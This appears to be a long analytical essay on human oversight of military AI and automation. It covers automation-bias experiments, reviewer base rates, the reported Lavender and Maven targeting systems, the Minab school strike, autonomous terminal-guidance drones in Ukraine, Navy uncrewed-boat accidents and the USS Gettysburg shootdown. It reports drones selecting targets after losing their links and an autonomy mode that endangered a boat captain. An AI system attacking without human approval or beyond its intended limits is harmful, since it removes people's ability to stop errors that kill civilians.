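After a disagreement, the online group did worse than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The robot's appearance made little difference. Participants reversed 67.9 per cent of their identifications with a humanlike robot that talked to them, and 65.1 per cent with a plain machine that displayed its answer in a text box.

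Participants had no way to check the answer, so it would be unfair to call this simple carelessness. They had seen the picture for less than a second and rated their confidence at about 55 out of 100. The online group also rated the robot as better at the task than they were. If participants believe a robot is exactly as accurate as they are, then when they disagree with it, both answers are equally likely to be right. Their main error was assuming the robot was competent without any evidence of its performance.

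The participants also considered the consequences. They were less willing to reverse a judgement that the people in the picture were civilians than one that they were enemies.

Participants in Horowitz and Kahn's study switched their answers in 23 per cent of rounds, including rounds in which the advice agreed with them. The correctness of the advice was set at random, so it would have disagreed with them about half the time. If they rarely switched after agreement, they switched in roughly 46 per cent of disagreements. That is closer to the rates in the drone experiments but still lower, perhaps because the aircraft remained partly visible or because participants had received feedback during practice.

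*People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence* describes an experiment in which participants tried to identify a terrorist from several people's scan results. Without advice, nobody chose person C. When participants learned that an AI had identified C, 35 per cent chose C, more than chose any other person. One explained that "advanced artificial intelligence cannot be wrong". Most participants still chose someone else.

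### From simulations to serving officers

Neither Horowitz and Kahn nor Holbrook and colleagues tested serving officers as a group. Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a reasonable substitute, because fairly junior personnel identify aircraft and the experimental task required no special expertise. But real operators train for months, can ask another unit what it sees and must answer to a commander. Holbrook and colleagues write that their task bears no resemblance to actual military procedures and call for tests with military and police personnel.

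Expertise might help but would probably not remove the problem. In the cockpit studies, experienced airline pilots shut down an engine because of a false fire message they could have checked.

Wartime conditions could also raise or lower the error rate. An officer reviewing a planned strike may have hours instead of seconds, and may know the area well. But the officer may also be tired, have dozens more targets to review and work for a commander who wants a long target list. Officers may have to explain to a superior why they rejected a target, while laboratory participants can reject a robot's advice without consequence. The experiments provide good evidence that people can abandon correct judgements because of bad advice, but no usable estimate of how often officers do so.

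### What a reviewer adds when enemies are rare

A reviewer's value also depends on what share of the objects the software examines are real targets. Suppose a system examines 1,000 tracks, of which 10 are hostile, and flags 95 per cent of the hostile tracks and 2 per cent of the others. On average it flags 9.5 hostile tracks and 19.8 harmless ones, so about two-thirds of its flags are wrong, even though it sorts 98 per cent of all tracks correctly.

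A reviewer then checks every flag, catches half of the false ones and wrongly clears a tenth of the true ones. The table compares this with a battle in which 200 of the 1,000 tracks are hostile. The figures are averages, so some aren't whole numbers.

| | 10 hostile tracks | 200 hostile tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile tracks flagged | 9.5 | 190 |
| Harmless tracks flagged | 19.8 | 16 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 68% | 8% |
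| Hostile tracks approved for attack | 8.6 | 171 |
| Harmless tracks approved for attack | 9.9 | 8 |
| Share of approvals that are wrong | 54% | 4% |

With 10 hostile tracks, the reviewer prevents about ten wrong attacks and lets one more enemy through. That may be an excellent trade, but more than half of the attacks the reviewer approves are still wrong. To reduce that share to 10 per cent, the reviewer would have to reject about 95 per cent of the false flags while still rejecting only a tenth of the true ones.

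With 200 hostile tracks, the same reviewer prevents 8 wrong attacks but lets 19 enemies go. This could still be worthwhile if the harmless tracks are airliners, but it would be hard to defend if the enemies are missiles and the harmless tracks are empty decoys. A commander therefore cannot judge a review procedure by the reviewer's skill alone.

Adding a second reviewer with the same abilities would reduce the wrong approvals in the first case to about five, or 39 per cent of the total, if the two reviewers make their mistakes independently. If both consult the same outdated record, the second may catch almost none of the errors the first missed.

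### Lavender and the twenty-second check

In April 2024 Yuval Abraham, a journalist for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, published the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers who had served during the war in Gaza. They described software called Lavender, which rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. They said that at one point early in the war it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. Lavender recommended people as targets, and the military carried out the attacks as a separate step.

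The officers said they often spent only about 20 seconds on a suspected junior militant before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. They also said the military had checked a sample of several hundred people and found Lavender right about 90 per cent of the time.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people it could attack. It also said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently.

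These accounts conflict directly over what Lavender did, but less over the checks, because the military described its rules and the officers described their practice. Both descriptions could be accurate if the rules required an independent examination and busy officers spent only a few seconds on it. The officers' accounts are detailed, but they are anonymous and reached the public through one journalist. Records of how long reviewers spent on each target, and how many they rejected, would be much better evidence, but the military has not published them.

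If the officers are right, checking that a target was male would have missed many of Lavender's errors. They said the armed wings had no women, so a woman on the list was an obvious mistake. But they also said that Lavender sometimes marked relatives of militants, civil defence workers or people who had acquired a militant's old phone, and many of these people were men.

An error rate of 10 per cent among 37,000 people would mean that 3,700 were wrongly marked, though the military did not attack everyone on the list. Reviewing the whole list would take about 206 hours at 20 seconds per person, or about 6,200 hours at ten minutes per person, which is four weeks' work for about 40 analysts. The military could have spent longer on each check despite the software's speed, though even ten minutes might not be enough.

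### Maven in Somalia and Iran

Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon project that used machine learning to find objects in drone video. The later Maven Smart System helps staff find points of interest and turn them into targets, but it does not fire weapons.

In *Maven's dawn*, a report for Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, Shabibi (2026) examined the project's early use in Somalia. Shabibi found that civilian harm rose after the US military introduced AI, and found no evidence that the AI had reduced it. The software may not have caused the rise, because the Trump administration also loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia in 2017. Still, the finding counts against the claim that such software by itself makes strikes safer.

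The United States used Maven on a much larger scale in the war that it and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), the attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, and 13,000 within a month. Five people familiar with the matter told The Washington Post, in a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), that both the US and Israeli militaries were using Maven.

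A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but each review could take longer because many people can work at once and planners can prepare targets before a war. Spending an hour rechecking each target would take 1,000 hours of work, or 42 people working for 24 hours without a break. This would be a serious burden, but well within the means of the US military if commanders had made it a condition of the attack. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators' time to review targets was "exceedingly small" and that mistakes would follow.

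### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the war, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and a pharmacy beside it. Counts of the dead differ:

- Michigan Public (2026) reported at least 165 in March.
- The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) gave at least 175 in the same month.
- Iranian state media counted 182, including 168 children.
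- Airwars (2026), in an assessment updated in October, counted at least 157 dead and 95 wounded.
- O'Connor gave 156 in November, including 120 children.

All the counts agree that most of the dead were children.

American planners believed the site was a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, but their information was out of date, according to Cohen's July 2026 CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. The information may have been outdated because the Defense Intelligence Agency had historically paid more attention to Iran's missiles, and to China and North Korea, than to Iran's navy (The New York Times, 2026).

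CNN's sources said that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date, and approved the strikes. Two said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, which drew on CNN's reporting, added that the Pentagon's target-development platform had built-in alerts prompting users to re-verify old information.

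If this is accurate, the software warned people to check and they overruled the warning, so Minab is not a straightforward case of automation bias. The commanders' decision is still hard to interpret, because nobody has said publicly how many targets carried the same warning. If most did, the warning would have given a reviewer little reason to single out the school. A system that blocked approval until somebody had examined a recent image would have been a stronger safeguard than an alert, just as forced checks work better than reminders in other interfaces.

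AI's role remains disputed. The New York Times reported that investigators examined whether AI models or other data-processing software were to blame. It also reported that Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, worked with Maven to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets. O'Connor wrote that media reports had blamed old intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Former officials told him that the AI systems had largely worked as their designers intended.

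An outdated record and an ignored warning are enough to explain how a school became a target, even without machine learning. AI may have made the error more likely by helping staff process targets faster than they could verify them. But no public evidence shows whether Maven proposed the school, ranked it or only displayed a target that people had entered years earlier.

In September 2026, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out the strike and had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission reported that the United States "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible" to verify the target (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*). The mission had asked to meet US officials but received no response.

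Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, an article for the news site Antiwar.com, emphasised the mission's conclusion that the attackers had aimed at the school building and had not hit it by accident while attacking the military site next door. This does not show that they knew it was a school, but a more accurate missile would not have helped, because the mistake was in the choice of target.

### An inquiry without published findings

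Within a week, the US military had strong evidence that it was responsible. By then, according to Cohen, staff had completed the first two stages of a standard damage assessment, which indicated that an American strike had hit the school. In March the military opened a formal investigation, which was to include interviews with planners, commanders and those who carried out the strike. The investigating officer, a general from outside US Central Command, submitted a first report to the command in April.

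In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, told Congress that the attack "correlated" with a US strike. In June, President Trump said that "nobody did that on purpose". Neither statement explained how the school had become a target. After more than 120 days, the Associated Press (2026) reported that the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released the findings. Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand demanded the findings within a week (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

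By early July the Pentagon had also not ordered the third stage of the damage assessment, in which analysts examine all the relevant intelligence. CNN's sources called this unprecedented for such a prominent strike. A US official replied that the formal investigation had replaced that stage, and that the delay reflected failures going back years. That may explain the slow publication, but not why Central Command kept the interviews from almost everyone. CNN's sources said the information could have helped commanders who were still launching strikes avoid similar mistakes.

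Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk was whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards", rather than whether a person or a machine had made the decision. Without such checks, a military cannot know how often its reviewers approve wrong targets, or whether new software helps or hinders them. As of 26 November 2026, the Pentagon had still not released its findings on Minab.

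## Stopping a drone after launch, 2022 to 2026

An officer who approves a strike may find out a minute later that the target is wrong, but can stop the strike only if the weapon can still receive an order. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, both armies have jammed each other's radio links so heavily that they have turned to drones that can complete an attack after losing contact with their operators.

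### Why jamming favoured drones that need no link

The most common attack drone in Ukraine is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small quadcopter carrying explosives. The pilot watches the drone's camera view through goggles and can turn the drone away at any moment before impact. A jammer floods the drone's radio frequencies with noise, so the pilot loses the picture or the controls and the drone often crashes. In July 2024, a Ukrainian official estimated that most FPV units were hitting their targets only 30 to 50 per cent of the time, according to the Christian Science Monitor. For new pilots, the rate could be as low as 10 per cent.

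One solution is a drone that unspools a fibre-optic cable, which carries video and commands without interference from radio noise. The Institute for the Study of War (2025), a Washington research group, found that both sides had trouble with machine learning in 2024 and early 2025 and expanded their use of cables instead. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that fibre-optic drones made up 70 per cent of those used by Ukraine's National Guard by September 2026, up from about a fifth. The cable also keeps a person in control until impact, but it limits how far the drone can fly and can snag or break.

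The other solution is terminal guidance, in which software uses the drone's camera to steer it through the last part of the attack. Trench Art dates the large-scale use of this technique to 2025 on FPV drones and to 2026 on longer-range, fixed-wing drones. Terminal guidance also helps where a hill or the curve of the Earth blocks the radio signal.

Armies would have reasons to want such drones even without jamming. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* describes a Ukrainian brigade that reported losing up to 70 per cent of its drone operators in one week. Ukraine is short of soldiers, and its leaders want operators to work far from the front.

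### From launch to impact

In 2025 a Ukrainian pilot known as Lipa and his navigator, Bober, attacked a warehouse near the village of Borysivka where they believed a Russian drone team was hiding. Jammers had already stopped two ordinary drones. Lipa used a Bumblebee, a drone from a venture led by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes the attack.

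| Stage | What happened | What a person could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | Lipa flew the drone by radio | Turn back |
| Search | Lipa and Bober compared the camera picture with a map | Reject the building |
| Target lock | Lipa locked on to the building and handed over control | Take control back, if the drone allowed it |
| Link loss | The signal failed during the descent | Nothing |
| Terminal guidance | The drone corrected its course and hit an outside wall | Nothing |

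The pilot can intervene only until the link fails and cannot know when that will happen, so it is safer to treat the lock as final.

If the link holds, a person can intervene much later. The Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics makes Underdog, a module that adds terminal guidance to other manufacturers' drones. In a test that the Times reporter watched, a pilot placed a cursor over a moving car and selected "pixel lock", and the unarmed drone dived at the car by itself. The pilot took back control just before impact and steered the drone away, then did the same on a second dive.

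Early Underdog modules could guide a drone over the last 400 metres, and by summer 2025 the range was 2,000 metres. At an illustrative speed of 100 kilometres per hour, a drone flies 400 metres in 14 seconds, enough time for a person to walk about 20 metres. It flies 2,000 metres in 72 seconds, enough time to walk about 100 metres. A longer range lets the pilot hand over control before the drone reaches the jammers, but also leaves more time for people to walk into the blast.

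The pilot's choice may also be less exact than the word "lock" suggests. Mex, a Ukrainian pilot whom Pavlov and Hunder interviewed for Reuters in November 2025, said his system had a memory of objects such as cars and motorcycles. If he set an aim point two or three kilometres from a car during the approach, the system would "adjust to it". This is useful if it adjusts to the car he wanted, but when two cars are close together, the software may have partly chosen the target.

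### Ways to stop or limit a drone

Aborting an attack requires a two-way link, because the operator has to see the problem as well as send the order. Someone also has to be watching, and a pilot who has handed over control and started preparing the next drone may miss a change even though the camera is still transmitting it.

Designers can program a drone to return, destroy itself, or disarm itself and fall if it loses the link to its operators. A returning drone must navigate back, possibly without satellite navigation, and brings live explosives to its own side. It may also lead the enemy to its operators. A drone that destroys itself may do so above a house. One that disarms itself and falls leaves explosives on the ground and equipment for the enemy to study.

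Time and area limits work without a link to the operator. A timer can stop a drone from attacking long after anyone last checked the situation, although much can change even in a few minutes. An area limit depends on the drone's estimate of its position. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026) explains how Ukrainian drones can navigate without satellite signals by comparing roads, rivers and other features with stored satellite images. If the comparison is wrong, the drone will misjudge its position and could attack outside the permitted area.

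Jamming can make attacks less predictable. On 2 December 2026, Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, said that Kyiv's defences blocked Shahed attack drones that relied on satellite navigation or radio control. He said those with autonomous guidance still got through and were hitting the city practically "at random" (UNITED24 Media, *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*). "Autonomous guidance" may mean only that the drones navigate without outside signals, not that they choose targets.

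Commanders can also restrict the types of target a drone may attack. This works only if the software recognises objects correctly, and it still allows attacks on every object of the permitted type. A drone limited to trucks could hit a military truck or one delivering food. Type and area limits therefore work better together, though neither accounts for civilians standing beside the target.

A preset wait before an attack gives a person time to confirm or refuse it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposes that US law require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous attack. Commanders could waive the rule, and urgent defensive systems would be exempt. Five seconds may be enough to cancel an obvious mistake, but it is short for checking a target from the beginning. If the link is down, no answer can arrive, so the designer must decide whether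 the drone attacks or aborts when the wait ends. Attacking by default means nobody has approved the attack, while aborting by default means an enemy can stop it by jamming the link.

### Why there is no obviously safe default

Suppose an army launches 100 drones and locks each on to a target. Something then changes that would make the operators want to cancel five of the attacks, and they cancel those where the link still works. Links fail as often for these five drones as for the other 95, and every drone that continues hits its target.

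| Links lost | Rule when the link fails | Sound attacks completed | Mistaken attacks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Continue | 95 | 1 |
| 20 | Break off | 76 | 0 |
| 80 | Continue | 95 | 4 |
| 80 | Break off | 19 | 0 |

If drones break off their attacks when they lose their links, the army gives up 19 sound attacks for each mistaken one it prevents, whether it loses 20 links or 80. When links fail by accident, a commander can estimate how many sound attacks will be lost and may well accept that number. But an enemy who knows the rule can jam more links and make the drones nearly useless. The Times found that jammers had become standard around valuable targets such as command bunkers and artillery, so the rule would protect the targets the attacker most wants to hit.

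If a drone continues its attack after losing its link, each jammer the enemy adds gives the attacker fewer chances to spare someone who has walked into view. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that autonomy is most useful where communications fail, which is also where nobody can recall the weapon.

A sensible compromise is to choose for each mission what the drone does if it loses its link. A drone attacking an isolated gun could continue, while one pursuing a vehicle towards a village could break off. However, crews would have another setting to remember, and people in US Navy trials in 2025 had trouble with simpler ones.

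### Mistaken commands in the US Navy's boat trials

On 23 June 2025 a support boat was towing an uncrewed vessel out of a California harbour when the vessel suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat, throwing its captain into the water. He escaped without serious injury. A Navy spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the vessel had received an "inadvertent command that turned the engine on".

A more detailed account comes from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, excerpted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026). The vessel's autonomy mode was supposed to stay off until it was well out to sea, but an operator on the dock accidentally sent a command that released its safety lock. The software then tried to keep the vessel 80 metres from every other object, although it was still tied to the towboat. The vessel sped up, slowed down and crossed back and forth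 in front of the towboat, whose captain had no way to take control. After he fell into the water, the vessel turned towards him, and another captain put his own boat between them.

The rule normally prevents collisions, but it depends on the vessel being free to move away, so here it helped cause the accident. The person in danger also had no stop control. Afterwards the developers added a physical button to block accidental commands and made the current mode more prominent on the boats. These are good remedies for the mistaken command and mode confusion, but the excerpt does not mention an emergency stop for the towboat.

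The following month, one uncrewed boat stalled during another test and a second boat struck it, then vaulted over its deck. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents resulted from software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and the added autonomy software. The Pentagon then paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers. L3Harris defended its product and said the operator who sent the mistaken command in June was not its employee.

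In a separate exercise in May, the Navy was trying to launch 30 boats running software from the defence company Anduril when boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled. The idle boats became a hazard to other vessels, and crews did not finish towing them ashore until 9 a.m. the next day. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, quoting The Wall Street Journal, reports that four sailors warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" if nobody corrected the software's configuration. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* quotes Anduril as replying, "We do fail … a lot".

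Anduril has a point, since trials are meant to find such faults. These boats carried no live ammunition. But no enemy was jamming the links or sending false commands during the trials.

### What drones in Ukraine do by themselves

Most drones in the war remain under full human control, and many of the others automate only part of an attack. A programmer with Ukraine's National Guard called such partial automation "task-level autonomy" in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*. The human role varies among the systems below.

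| System | What people decide | What the drone does by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Underdog module | The particular object to attack | Follows the object and hits it |
| Octopus interceptor | The rules for attacking incoming drones | Finds and destroys drones without approval for each one |
| Hornet loitering munition | Unclear; at least the mission | Homes in on a target, and may also select it |
| Russian Molniya with an Nvidia computer | The site to attack | Chooses an object at the site |

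Octopus is an autonomous weapon under the American definition, but its targets carry no people. Hornet is harder to classify. RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, describes drones of this kind as homing in "semi-autonomously". George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War told FRANCE 24 that Hornet can select its target independently once it enters Russian territory, according to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (2026). The classification matters because Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornets in the three months to September 2026, mostly with AI guidance and targeting, a defence source told Janes (2026). Ukraine has said a human must make any decision to strike.

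The clearest reported case of a drone choosing its own target and killing civilians occurred in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. A Russian Molniya, a small drone resembling a model aeroplane, flew towards a petrol station, crashed into a wall and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. Kramer (2026) reported in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that people had programmed the drone to go to that station, where it picked its exact target, most likely propane tanks.

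According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of Kramer's report, the drones had cameras but no antennas for an operator's signals, and the group of about six was transmitting nothing. Investigators found small Nvidia computers inside, with terrain images for navigation and code that they said listed the types of object to attack. The missing antennas are strong evidence that nobody was steering the drones, but a drone flying to fixed coordinates would not need an antenna either. The code is better evidence that the drones selected targets, though only Ukrainian experts appear to have examined it. Times reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model.

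There is less evidence for an earlier case. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) relays a New Scientist report that a Ukrainian manufacturer sent ten fully autonomous quadcopters towards the front near Bakhmut in about 2024. The drones were set to destroy everything they encountered and reportedly killed two Russian soldiers. The account comes from the manufacturer, and the test was a one-off. Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has said that Ukrainian forces are testing drones in Crimea that select their own targets.

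### Hit rates and errors

CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* estimates that autonomous navigation raises the share of successful attacks from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. At the midpoints, an army would need an average of about 6.7 drones per hit without autonomous navigation and 1.3 with it. DroneXL (2026), citing The New York Times, reports a hit rate of more than 70 per cent for Bumblebee and similar drones from Schmidt's venture.

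Terminal guidance very likely improves hit rates, because a drone that keeps flying through jamming will hit more often than one that crashes. The size of the improvement is much less certain, because experienced units may receive the new drones first and pilots may save them for easier or harder targets. There seems to be no public trial of similar crews attacking similar targets with and without terminal guidance. Hit rates also do not measure how often drones hit the wrong thing, unless somebody checks what they struck.

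Makers' figures are even weaker evidence of accuracy. According to a pamphlet, Bumblebee had flown more than 1,000 combat flights by spring 2025, and NORDA had supplied over 50,000 Underdog modules by the end of that year. Outside evidence mostly confirms that the technology exists and sometimes works. Russian technicians, who had no reason to advertise a Ukrainian weapon, took apart a damaged Bumblebee and praised its electronics but noted deficiencies typical of a prototype. RSIS cites 130 analyst-assessed strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May 2026, but such counts leave out the drones that missed.

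In footage from January 2024, a Russian Lancet-3 loitering munition locked on to an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. The error apparently harmed nobody, but the same swerve in a town could have killed people whom no operator had chosen to target.

### What operators report

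Mex told Pavlov and Hunder that without the guidance system he could not have hit what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometres away. But Bohdan, a pilot in another Ukrainian brigade, told Euromaidan Press that AI targeting was "still raw, unfinished tech" and struggled with a vehicle driving over uneven ground. In the Underdog test, a drone had followed a moving car, but the car was alone, in daylight, with nothing in the way. A captain responsible for new technology in Lipa's brigade and other technicians told the Times that such weapons tended to be less accurate than those under skilled human control.

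These accounts are compatible, since terminal guidance may be worse than a good pilot with a clear signal but much better than any pilot without one. It may also help beginners a great deal. The newsletter Ukraine's Arms Monitor predicts that letting operators of bomber drones click on a target, instead of correcting for wind and movement themselves, would shorten training and reduce stress. But pilots may then lose the skill of flying the final approach themselves, as Bainbridge would expect.

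Evidence about fatigue is scarcer. The Cipher Brief warns that exhausted staff may approve recommendations they cannot properly review. Its example is Avengers, Ukrainian target-recommendation software that can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week. Checking them at one minute each would take 200 hours, or the full working week of five people. The article does not report how long staff spend on each target or how often they reject one.

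### Does the pilot's decision still hold at impact?

Supporters of terminal guidance can argue that a person still chooses the target, and that the software only does the flying the pilot would otherwise have done by hand. Armies have long used homing missiles in the same way, and nobody can recall an artillery shell. Some experts go further and say that AI weapons should be safer than shells, because they can examine what they are about to hit.

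This argument is strong when the target is an isolated gun and the flight after lock lasts a few seconds, but weaker for a moving vehicle at 2,000 metres. During the 72-second flight, the vehicle may stop beside a bus, or the soldiers in it may get out and surrender. A pilot with a working link could see this and turn the drone away. A drone with terminal guidance therefore offers less control than an ordinary FPV drone, even if it offers as much as artillery. Under jamming, however, the alternative may be a shell or a drone that crashes somewhere unplanned.

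The argument also assumes that the drone attacks the object the person chose. The argument therefore fails for the Lancet that swerved into debris, and it does not apply to the Molniya in Zaporizhzhia, because the operators had chosen only the petrol station, not a specific object there. The Molniya had no antenna, so nobody could recall it after launch. An abort control might not have saved the three people it killed, though, because its operators had deliberately sent it to a place where civilians buy fuel.

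## Friendly aircraft shot down between 2024 and 2026

An air-defence crew can usually hold fire, and can sometimes stop a missile already in flight, whereas a drone pilot loses that control when the radio link fails. On 22 December 2024, the crew of the American cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at F/A-18 fighters returning to the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman. The first destroyed a fighter just after its two crew members ejected. The second narrowly missed another fighter, and nobody died.

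Gettysburg uses Aegis, whose crews Scharre had treated as an example of high reliability. The ship was also the first cruiser of its class to have a major air-defence modernisation, according to TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser*. In December 2025 the Navy released a heavily redacted 152-page report on its investigation.

### The night of the shootdown

The Truman sailed with a group of warships called a carrier strike group, and Gettysburg coordinated the group's air defence. On the evening of 21 December, the group launched its first strikes on the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement in Yemen that had been attacking ships in the Red Sea for more than a year. The Houthis struck back sooner than Gettysburg's crew expected. The strike group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, according to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation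 Findings Released*.

To counter this attack, commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to intercept drones and missiles. Captain Justin Hodges, who commanded Gettysburg, told investigators that the change surprised him. He had called his superiors that night to raise concerns, Air Force Times reported.

According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025), a new team was taking over in Gettysburg's combat information centre as the jets returned. At about the same time, a helicopter was landing on the ship, which reduced the ship's radar coverage. The ship's IFF and the radar on an E-2D, an early-warning aircraft supporting the group, also malfunctioned. People on Gettysburg believed that all the friendly aircraft had landed. When two more appeared on the screens as "unknown", the team took them for anti-ship missiles.

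The timeline combines details from Air Force Times and WHRO's *Navy finds USS Truman’s stint in Red Sea was marred* (2025). Times are in UTC, so the date was still 21 December.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 5 p.m. | Aircraft take off for the strikes |
| About 6 p.m. to just after 9 p.m. | The group's main data link is down |
| 11:25 p.m. | Gettysburg fires at the first fighter; the strike group's lawyer notices friendly markings on the supposed missile |
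| 92 seconds later | Gettysburg fires at the second fighter |
| Soon afterwards | Someone on Gettysburg shouts "abort", stopping an attack on a third fighter |
| Until almost 11:30 p.m. | The officer on watch for the group's staff gives no order to cease fire |

During those minutes a voice on the radio also said, "Stop shooting at us." It is unclear whether this call came before the second shot.

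Investigators treated the engagement as the captain's decision and called it "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps*. Nothing in the released findings suggests that Aegis fired by itself.

Accounts of the second missile differ. The fighter's crew used their afterburners to try to outrun it, and the pilot had a hand on the ejection handle. They saw the missile's motor burn out, felt their aircraft shake as the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind them, and watched it explode in the water. *Stress of Houthi Combat Was a Key Factor* (2025) reports that the ship stopped the missile shortly before impact. If so, someone on Gettysburg used the last control available and saved both crew members. But the crew might have seen much the same thing if the missile had missed on its own.

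### Equipment faults

Three systems should have helped Gettysburg recognise the jets: IFF; Link 16, a radio network on which friendly aircraft report their position and identity; and Cooperative Engagement Capability, which combines radar data from several ships and aircraft into shared tracks. CAPSS (2026), an Indian defence research centre, writes that Gettysburg deployed with known problems in all three.

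TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* gives the most detailed public account. The identification friend or foe (IFF) system failed intermittently. Sometimes the screens showed old replies or left out encrypted ones, and sometimes the system did not match replies to the shared tracks. The Link 16 data link had also dropped out repeatedly in the days before the shootdown. It was working again about two hours beforehand, but investigators still listed a fault in the position reports it carries from friendly aircraft.

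The team on duty did not know that the IFF was malfunctioning. They had just taken over, and nobody had properly reported the failures up the chain of command. However, several sailors told investigators that the IFF often failed, so at least some of the crew knew it was unreliable.

According to Air Force Times, investigators blamed an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. This belief is hard to excuse because both had been failing on the ship for weeks. The automation bias was unusual because the crew relied on something the machine did not show, and the screens labeled the jets as missiles only after people had decided that they were.

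A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF software problem affected ships across the fleet, and that more than 30 of the Navy's surface warships had taken part in the fighting. The fault alone therefore does not explain why Gettysburg fired. But other ships may rarely have had friendly jets returning during a missile attack, so their record does not show that their crews would have done better.

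### Training and command

Gettysburg had operated with its strike group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. A planned ten-day group exercise was cut to two days because the Navy did not have enough refuelling ships on the East Coast. One strike group official told investigators that they had no time to learn from what went wrong in the exercise and try something else.

Gettysburg also took no part in planning that night's strikes. Its watch team did not understand when the strikes would take place, how the aircraft would leave and return, or how the Houthis might respond. The carrier's air wing had prepared an air-defence briefing, but the group's air and missile defence commander had not fully approved it and some units never received it.

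The missing plan was probably as important as the faulty IFF. A team that knows when and by what route its aircraft will return can recognise them even if no transponder responds. Gettysburg's team lacked both a reliable electronic check and a good understanding of the plan, and the shortage of shared training made anyone less likely to notice both gaps.

Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa, accepted part of the blame when he approved the report. He wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk from the group's equipment problems and limited proficiency. He believed an accurate assessment would have encouraged people to question what they were told.

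### Warnings in the control room

The Navy expects sailors to give "forceful backup", which means challenging a mistake firmly enough to stop it, even when a superior makes it. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists the absence of forceful backup on the cruiser as a cause of the shootdown. According to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*, investigators concluded that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent it.

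Some people had correct information but did not act on it effectively. The group's lawyer saw friendly markings on the track. The Washington Times (2025) reported that "multiple data points" should have shown Gettysburg's team that the aircraft were friendly. Speed may have been one of them, since a jet preparing to land usually flies much more slowly than a cruise missile. People were confused about what Gettysburg was shooting at, and they ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. Investigators found that Hodges had low situation awareness and that his team could not help him regain it.

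They also thought the admiral in charge of the strike group should have stopped the second shot. That would have been difficult but possible, as he had 92 seconds to learn of the first shot, realise that its target was friendly and get an order to the ship. No general cease-fire order was given for more than three minutes after the second shot, which is harder to defend.

Fatigue may have slowed the team's reactions. Some people had been on watch for more than nine hours, while others had just arrived and did not know what had already failed. A longer handover might have helped the new arrivals, but it would have kept the tired ones at their consoles longer.

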